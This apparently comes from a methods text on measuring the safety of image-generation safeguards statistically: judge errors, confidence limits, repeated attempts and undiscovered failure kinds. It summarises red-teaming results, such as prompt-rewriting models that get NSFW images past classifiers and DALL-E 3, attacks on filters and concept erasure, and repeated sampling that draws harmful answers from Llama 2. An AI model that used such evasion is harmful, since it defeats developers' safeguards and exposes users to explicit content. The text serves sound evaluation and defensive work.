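Testers often describe a judge by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy combines both kinds of error and doesn't show which is more common. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the same judge is 80% accurate on two equally unsafe systems but gives them measured rates of 46% and 60%. The error rates in the table follow from those figures.

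| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Unsafe outputs caught (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Safe outputs wrongly flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

Most of the judge's errors on system A are unsafe outputs it missed, so the measured rate of unsafe outputs is too low. On system B, most are safe outputs it wrongly flagged, so the measured rate is too high. A reader who saw only the measured rates would conclude that system A was safer.

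A judge can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the language model Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which two judges often misclassified as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. The same problem could arise with image safeguards. If one safeguard replaces nude figures with people in swimwear and another replaces them with landscapes, a detector that counts bare bellies as unsafe will raise more false alarms for the first.

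Judges can also make different errors for different attacks on the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

### How a change of scene affects the judge

An image classifier may recognise a nude figure in one setting and miss a similar figure in another. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, call such changes to the harmless parts of a picture "context shifts". They tested image classifiers, including the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini, on 36,000 varied NSFW pictures they had made with generative AI tools. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

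The researchers then trained a language model on these failures to rewrite prompts it had not seen before. The rewriting made pictures up to six times as likely to escape detection. It also worked on commercial systems, and with the image generator DALL-E 3 it raised the chance of getting an NSFW picture from zero to over 50%. The researchers report similar failures for the image generator Nano Banana and the video generators Sora and Veo 3.

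These miss rates apply to a collection that the researchers built to explore context shifts, so they are not estimates for ordinary pictures. The collection contains only NSFW pictures, so it also can't be used to measure how often a classifier flags safe ones, and a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

A shift in context can make a successful attack look weak, because the judge misses more of the unsafe pictures. Suppose a judge normally misses 10% of unsafe pictures, and an attack raises this to 60%. If 10% of the attack's pictures are unsafe, the judge will flag only 4% of the total instead of 9%, leaving false alarms aside. The tester may then wrongly conclude that the attack works less well than plain prompts. Testers can avoid this by measuring the judge's miss rate on pictures from that attack.

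### When the safeguard and the test share a detector

The problem is worse if the safeguard uses the same detector as the judge. Suppose an unprotected model produces nude pictures for 10% of prompts, and an image checker catches 80% of them. Users still receive nude pictures for 2% of prompts. If the tester judges the delivered pictures with the same detector and threshold, the measured rate is zero, because the checker has already removed every picture the detector flags. The formula cannot correct this, since the judge's true positive rate on the delivered pictures is also zero.

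The nudity test by Xiong and colleagues has this problem because they use NudeNet both to control their feedback loop and to do the final count. Their attack tests avoid the problem because they ran those tests without the loop.

The published timings suggest that the loop may have used a lower threshold than the final count. A picture took 3.21 seconds with the loop switched off and 6.43 seconds if the software always drew it twice. The average on I2P was 4.09 seconds, so the loop redrew about 27% of the pictures. Yet without the loop, NudeNet found nudity in at most 47 of the 4,703 pictures, or 1%. A lower threshold would explain some of this gap, because the loop would also redraw doubtful pictures that the final count would have passed. Alternatively, the researchers may have timed the loop on a riskier group of prompts.

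Using the same detector in a method and in its test is less serious if the detector does not choose which pictures users receive. Xiang and colleagues used NudeNet to decide where to add clothing to their training pictures, but judged the results with LLaVA-Guard. In their test on removing a celebrity's likeness, they used the same face detector to locate the celebrity in the training pictures and to check whether the likeness had gone. The erased model could in theory have learned to fool that particular detector, so checking with a second face detector would be useful.

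Zhu ran three detectors on the same 1,500 pictures from each model: NudeNet, a classifier that looks at the whole picture, and a classifier based on CLIP. Their estimates of how common nudity was differed greatly. For models where NudeNet flagged between 0.8% and 18% of pictures, the CLIP classifier flagged between 29% and 99%. Their agreement on individual pictures was at most 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all three detectors ranked the erasure methods in the same order, so the ranking is much better supported than any of the rates.

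The repair of UCE relied partly on pictures that NudeNet had flagged. Zhu also checked the result with the whole-picture classifier, which had no part in the repair. The share of pictures it flagged fell from 21.8% to 0.13%, or two in 1,500. This is good evidence that the repair did more than hide nudity from NudeNet.

Somebody has to look at the pictures, whether or not separate detectors agree on a ranking. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* cautions that disagreement alone does not show which detector is right. The detectors may differ only in how severe an image must be before they flag it. Agreement is not proof either, because different detectors can have the same blind spots. Q16 and Stable Diffusion's image checker, for example, both depend on CLIP.

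### A procedure for judging a test

Testers should write down their criteria before they see the results. For nudity, the criteria need to cover swimwear, paintings, medical drawings, partly hidden bodies and figures too garbled to recognise. A few example pictures, some safe and some unsafe, help raters apply the criteria consistently. If the categories have levels of severity, each level needs its own criteria.

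People then label a sample of pictures from every scenario in the test. They have to label pictures rather than prompts because, as *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out, the same prompt can give a safe or an unsafe picture depending on the model and the random seed. At least two people should label each picture independently, without knowing which system produced it or what the automatic judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form and warns that this pulls people's answers towards the verdict.

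A simple random sample may contain very few unsafe pictures, so sampling flagged and unflagged pictures separately is more efficient. Suppose a scenario has 2,000 pictures, one for each goal, and the judge flags 100 of them, a measured rate of 5%. Raters check all 100 and find 62 unsafe. They also check 400 of the 1,900 unflagged pictures, chosen at random, and find four unsafe. At that rate, the judge missed about 19 unsafe pictures among the 1,900.

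| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 19 | 1,881 | 1,900 |
| Total | 81 | 1,919 | 2,000 |

The corrected rate is 81 out of 2,000, or about 4.1%. The judge's TPR is 62/81, or 77%, and its FPR is 38/1,919, or 2.0%. Putting these into the formula gives the same corrected rate. The estimate depends heavily on the four unsafe pictures in the unflagged sample. If the raters had found ten, the corrected rate would be 5.5%. Testers therefore need to publish counts as well as percentages, so that readers can work out the sampling error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for errors in both the test and the labelled sample, and a way to divide the labelling work that narrows the interval.

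Labelling a new sample for every scenario is expensive, so testers may want to correct a new model's result using the judge's error rates from another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is valid only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models. A small labelled sample from the new model can reveal a large difference in those rates.

Raters should check a random sample of the unflagged pictures even if the judge flags nothing. They can also check the pictures that came closest to the threshold, where missed nudity or violence is more likely. Any unsafe picture among these counts as a failure of the safeguard. But testers should keep these extra pictures out of the random sample, because they would make the judge's miss rate look too high.

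## Calculating what the success rates support

A test produces a count, such as no unsafe pictures from 100 prompts. The safeguard will face other prompts later, and a different 100 might have given a different count. Confidence limits show how far chance alone could have moved the result. The limits below assume the judge was right about every picture, so testers need to check the pictures or correct for the judge's errors first.

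### When no prompt succeeds

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from some source and none of them leads to an unsafe picture. If a share p of all prompts in that source would succeed, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. If the true failure rate p were above that limit, a test of n prompts would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

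If a model has no failures in 1,000 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 unsafe pictures in a million similar prompts. A larger test lowers this upper limit but never brings it to zero.

In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a prompt filter that scores each prompt from the activity inside the image model's text encoder. They attacked it with software that could only send prompts and see the results. For 100 target prompts, neither an automatic classifier nor a panel of three people found any unsafe pictures. The 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is therefore about 3%.

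Even without AEIOU, the attack succeeded for only 46 of the 100 targets, according to the panel. That test used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that only checked prompts for sensitive words. The attack may have failed on the other 54 for reasons unrelated to the filter. If only the 46 count, the upper limit rises to 6.3%. Wang and colleagues also picked the 100 targets for their clearly unsafe meaning, so the result is not evidence about prompts that look harmless.

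They then tried a stronger attacker, who had a copy of the text encoder and knew how AEIOU worked. This attacker succeeded for 28 of the 100 targets according to the panel and 31 according to the classifier. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's figure is 19% to 38%, so chance cannot explain the difference from zero. The 3% limit applies only to the weaker attacker.

Wang and colleagues added 25 successful attack prompts to the filter's training data and gave them extra weight. The panel then counted six successes, which gives an interval of 2% to 13% for the success rate. If the 25 prompts came from attacks on the same 100 targets, that result is probably too favourable to the filter. When they combined the original filter with ESD, an erasure method, neither attack succeeded, which again gives an upper limit of 3% for each attack's success rate.

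A developer can also calculate how large a test a claim requires. To support "at most 1 in 1,000 prompts from this log yields a violent picture" at 95% confidence, the test needs 2,995 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, or 4,742 with one failure. The developer has to choose between these plans in advance. A developer who starts with 2,995 prompts and extends the test to 4,742 after seeing one failure will pass a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

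### A few failures

Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against Semantic Surgery, which subtracts a concept from the prompt's embedding, in four of 380 attempts, a rate of 1.05%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.7%. At the lower rate, four or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and at the upper rate, four or fewer would.

Xiong and colleagues explain in an appendix that these prompts tried to bring back erased objects, so the 1.05% is not a result about nudity. The best competing method, MACE, had a rate of 3.95% (15 successes), with an interval of 2.2% to 6.4%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but a direct comparison is more sensitive. Xiong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0089, meaning that if the methods were equally good, Semantic Surgery would lead by this much by chance less than 1% of the time.

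Their calculation, a one-sided Fisher's exact test, treats the results as two separate samples, although both methods apparently faced the same 380 prompts. A paired test would use only the prompts on which one method failed and the other didn't. Its p-value would be 0.0005 if MACE also failed on all four of the prompts that Semantic Surgery failed on, and 0.0096 if MACE failed on none of them. Semantic Surgery's lead is statistically significant in both cases, as long as the prompts are independent of one another.

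Xiong and colleagues report a 0.0% success rate for a second attack, which could use the model's internals, but they don't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true rate. That limit would be 26% if none of 10 prompts succeeded and 1% if none of 300 did.

### Prompts that fail together

The same attack method produced all 380 prompts. A safeguard that blocks one of them will probably block others that work the same way, and a weakness that lets one through may let through several. If so, the 380 results contain less information than 380 independent results would.

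Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar prompts. The correlation r is 0 if the prompts in a group are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the size of an equally informative independent sample.

Xiong and colleagues used ten kinds of object in their main erasure tests. If the attack prompts were evenly divided among them, each group would have 38 prompts. With an invented correlation of 0.08 between results in the same group, the design effect would be 1 + 37 × 0.08 = 3.96, and the 380 prompts would provide as much information as about 96 independent prompts. Four successes in 380 would then be roughly equivalent to one in 95, which gives an interval of 0.03% to 5.7%, with an upper limit twice as high as before. A breakdown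 of the four successes by object would help readers judge the correlation. If all four involved the same object, the success rate for that object would be over 10%.

Whatever the value of r, the interval doesn't cover other attack methods, because the sample contains only one. AEIOU stopped one attack completely but let another succeed for 28 targets, so the choice of method can matter far more than the number of prompts. If one treated attack methods as a random sample, a single unsuccessful method would give an upper limit of 95% on the share of methods that succeed.

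Ignoring how measurements are grouped can make a large experiment look more precise than it is. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examines how unsafe pictures in the training data affect a text-to-image model's output. The researchers trained five copies of a model on data without unsafe pictures, each from a different random seed, and measured each copy's unsafe rate using five image-generation seeds. Their 95% interval for the unsafe rate is 16.7% to 18.8%, which is as wide as it would be if all 25 measurements were independent. But 55% of the variance came from the training seeds, of which there were only five. Accounting for that alone widens the interval to roughly 15% to 20%.

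The main finding still holds, because the rate for models whose training data was 1.21% unsafe was about 22%. The wider interval matters for claims about a training method. A developer making a claim about one finished model can ignore the training seed, but still has to allow for the seeds used to generate the pictures.

### Repeated attempts and random seeds

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each of K independent attempts at a goal succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

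1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A 1% chance of success per attempt thus becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over the 392 attempts in the Llama 2 experiment by Huang and colleagues. A clean test is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Finding no failures in 1,000 single attempts is consistent with a failure rate of 0.3% per attempt, and if every goal had that rate, an attacker with 392 attempts would succeed 69% of the time.

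Predicting the result of many attempts requires knowing how the chance of success varies between goals, as well as its average. Suppose that attacks on 100 goals succeed 2% of the time on average. If every goal has a 2% chance per attempt, attacks will succeed at least once on about 64% of the goals in 50 attempts. But if attacks always succeed on two goals and never on the other 98, that share stays at 2% however many attempts are made. When the chances differ between goals, a calculation from the average gives only an upper limit on the share of goals with at least one success.

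Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they repeated part of the Llama 2 experiment. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under each of 49 settings for how the model selects words. The success rate for a single answer stayed at around 20% except under the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from practically zero to a small chance for others, and 49 attempts are often enough for such prompts to succeed at least once.

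They then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack, 50 times each, with settings that made its answers very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts each, the best had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, and some of the 160 requests were harmless. Even so, a new attack method has to beat repetition before anyone can credit its success to the method.

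Testers of image models can repeat plain prompts with different random seeds for the same purpose. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of text-to-video models, found that the verdict differed between two seeds for 32% of the targets. The researchers' search software succeeded for 46.7% of 60 targets when scored on the seed it had used to choose its prompts, compared with 11.7% for the direct prompts. On four new seeds, the rates fell to 7.5% for the software and 5.3% for the direct prompts.

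The software tried several prompts per target and kept the best, so it also kept the lucky results. If the true success rate is 7.5%, choosing the best of six candidates can produce an apparent rate of up to 37%, and choosing the best of 13 up to 64%. By the same formula, direct prompts with a 5.3% success rate could reach up to 28% with six seeds and 51% with 13. Most of the search's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

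The relevant success rate depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants one unsafe output can try repeatedly and keep any success, so the result should include the number of attempts. An attacker who wants to share a reliable prompt needs it to work on new seeds. The researchers recommend measuring success on seeds that were not used to choose the prompts. A tester can report both rates, along with the rate for plain prompts given the same number of attempts.

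Attempts are not always independent. A prompt filter such as AEIOU gives the same prompt the same score every time, so a new seed helps an attacker only if the prompt passes the filter. The formula therefore overstates the risk if a tester applies it to the system as a whole.

### Averages and the worst category

A low average can hide a category in which the safeguard often fails. If 14 categories count equally and the overall success rate is 2%, one category could have a rate of 28% and the other 13 a rate of zero. With 100 prompts in each category, that would be 28 successes in 1,400 prompts. The interval for the overall rate would be 1.3% to 2.9%, while the interval for the weak category would be 19% to 38%.

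Published results show large gaps of this kind. AEIOU missed 1.7% of unsafe prompts overall, but 0.4% of sexual prompts and 6.6% of those about illegal activities. When Wang and colleagues built a version with a separate score for each category, it missed 2.8% of the prompts about illegal activities, but its miss rate for hateful prompts rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. In the object tests by Xiong and colleagues, the erasure method UCE failed on 28.2% of paraphrased prompts on average, but on 2% of those about deer and 62% of those about birds. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports separate rates for 11 categories, ranging from zero to more than 85% depending on the category, the attack, the model and the judge.

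Each category needs its own limit, but the more limits there are, the more likely it is that at least one is too low. In the example with 14 categories, 13 had no successes in 100 prompts, and the usual rule gives each of them an upper limit of 3.0%. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 14 independent limits, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

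The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of categories. The chance that at least one limit is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so all 14 limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence. For a category with no successes in n prompts, the corrected limit is

1 − (0.05/14)^(1/n) ≈ 5.6/n.

If a model blocks all 100 randomly sampled prompts in each of 14 categories, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3.0% for any single category, but 5.5% if the bounds must hold for all 14 categories at once. Lowering the 5.5% bound to 3% takes about 185 prompts per category, or 2,590 in all, again with every prompt blocked.

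The 5.6 grows slowly as the number of categories rises, reaching 9.7 for a grid of 840 scenarios. The main difficulty with such a grid is therefore the small number of prompts in each cell. If none of four prompts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%, even without a correction.

Chance may also explain why one category in a test has the highest failure rate. Semantic Surgery failed on 6% of paraphrased prompts about ships, compared with an average of 2%. All the rates for paraphrased prompts are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 prompts per object, so the 6% would be three failures. If all ten objects had a true failure rate of 2%, at least one would still show three or more failures 56% of the time. The result for ships justifies testing more prompts about ships, but it does not show that the method is worse at erasing them. If each object had 50 prompts, UCE failed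 once on deer and 31 times on birds, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

Success rates count all failures alike. A developer who has fixed every known weakness would want to know how likely the next attempt is to reveal a new one. Software testers have the same problem when they run a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a solution from ecologists, who use a sample of a rainforest's insects to estimate what share of the insects there belong to species they have not yet seen.

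The estimate uses a formula named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n attempts revealed f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once each, the probability that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about

f₁/n.

If 12 kinds of failure (such as "bloody scenes from Spanish prompts that got past the filter") each appeared exactly once in 2,000 attempts, the next attempt has about a 0.6% chance of revealing a new kind. This is the chance that an attempt picked at random from the 2,000 is of a kind not found among the other 1,999. Only the 12 attempts that were the sole examples of their kind meet that condition, and 12/2,000 is 0.6%. Safe pictures count as one very common kind.

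The chance that the next attempt fails in a new way is different from the failure rate. If 60 of the 2,000 attempts failed, the next attempt has about a 3% chance of failing and a 0.6% chance of failing in a new way.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out how accurate the estimate is. Its average error in either direction is at most 1/n, or 0.05 percentage points here. For large n, the expected squared error for any one sample is approximately

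(1/n) · [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)],

where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If f₂ is 5, the typical error is the square root of this, about 0.23 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.1%. A strict guarantee is much harder to get. Rajaraman and colleagues quote an older bound that holds for every possible distribution of kinds, but for 2,000 attempts at 95% confidence it allows an error of more than 100 percentage points.

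The same counts can help a tester decide whether to continue. Böhme uses f₁²/(2f₂) to estimate how many kinds remain undiscovered, which gives about 14 in this example. His extrapolation formulas predict that another 2,000 attempts would reveal about eight of them and lower the chance that an attempt finds a new kind from 0.6% to about 0.26%.

If the test found no failures, f₁ for failures is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Böhme therefore sorts the harmless results into kinds as well. Any failure would then be a new kind, so f₁/n estimates an upper limit on the chance of a failure. But if 40 kinds of harmless result appeared once each in 2,000 attempts, that limit would be 2%, while the simple 3/n rule gives 0.15%. The simple rule is therefore more useful after a test with no failures, if the prompts were drawn at random.

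All of these estimates assume that past and future attempts come from the same source and do not influence one another. Attack software that learns from earlier results breaks this assumption. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer that learns this way on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. This is encouraging, but unsafe pictures may follow different patterns from software bugs.

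The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. If the tester puts all 60 failures into one kind called "unsafe", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If every failure counts as its own kind, f₁ is 60 and the estimate equals the failure rate of 3%. Testers therefore need to choose the grouping before they see the results, and base it on what they would do about a failure. For example, two failures that the same repair would prevent could count as one kind.

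The remaining assumption is that the attacker's resources and tools are no better than the tester's. Böhme states this limit in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) and gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the phone's battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the fault, so its estimate leaves the fault out. Similarly, a test with only English prompts gives no estimate for failures that only Hindi prompts would reveal. The estimate also leaves out any kind of unsafe picture that the judge overlooks.

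Some researchers doubt that testing can support any such conclusion. Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor, who argue that even a year of testing without a failure gives no degree of confidence that a program has no faults. He also discusses Rushby's argument that an engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, whereas software can behave very differently on two almost identical inputs. Böhme replies that the Good–Turing estimate needs no smoothness and no assumption about how many kinds exist. His reply holds for the chance of meeting a new failure, but it does not answer Hamlet and Taylor's point about whether any fault exists, because a prompt that succeeds may exist even if the tester's software would almost never generate it.

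Testers often decide when to stop by intuition. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough or what remaining risk was acceptable, so each researcher decided from experience. Böhme suggests that certifiers set a numerical threshold instead, and a developer of image safeguards could also set one before starting a test.

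### Scenarios with too few tests

A tester may have seen every important scenario at least once and still know little about most of them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing idea to this problem. They divide everything a system may encounter into states, and define

B(τ) = the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the sample.

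With τ = 1, this is the probability of meeting a state that the sample missed, which the Good–Turing formula estimates. With τ = 5, it is the probability of meeting a state that has at most four examples in the sample.

Pal and colleagues calculated B(5) for data from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions, and got 94.9% for both. In the hospital data, about 261 of the 275 admissions therefore had a main diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. The researchers used each state's share of the sample as its probability instead of applying the Good–Turing formula. This gives states that never appeared a probability of zero, so the true values could be higher.

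They see the agreement between such different fields as evidence of a general problem in machine learning. The evidence is weak, because B depends heavily on how finely one divides the states, and they divided the sensor data more finely for this comparison than in their other analyses. In a second set of sensor data, B rose when they increased the number of states from 14 to 78.

The measure behaves the same way for image safeguards. If a tester spreads 3,000 runs evenly over a grid of 840 scenarios, every scenario gets three or four runs, so B(5) is 100%. If the tester groups the same runs by 14 categories alone, each category gets about 214, and B(5) is zero. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which grouping the tester chose.

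A high B does not mean that the safeguard fails in the neglected scenarios, only that the test has little evidence about them. Pal and colleagues split a system's accuracy into a part for well-covered states and a part for the rest, and the same can be done for attack success:

overall rate = (1 − B) × rate in covered scenarios + B × rate in the others.

Suppose 10% of an attacker's possible goals involve languages the tester left out, and the upper limit on the success rate for the other 90% is 1%. Without evidence about the missing languages, the overall success rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Testing more prompts in the languages already covered can lower that limit by at most 0.9 percentage points.
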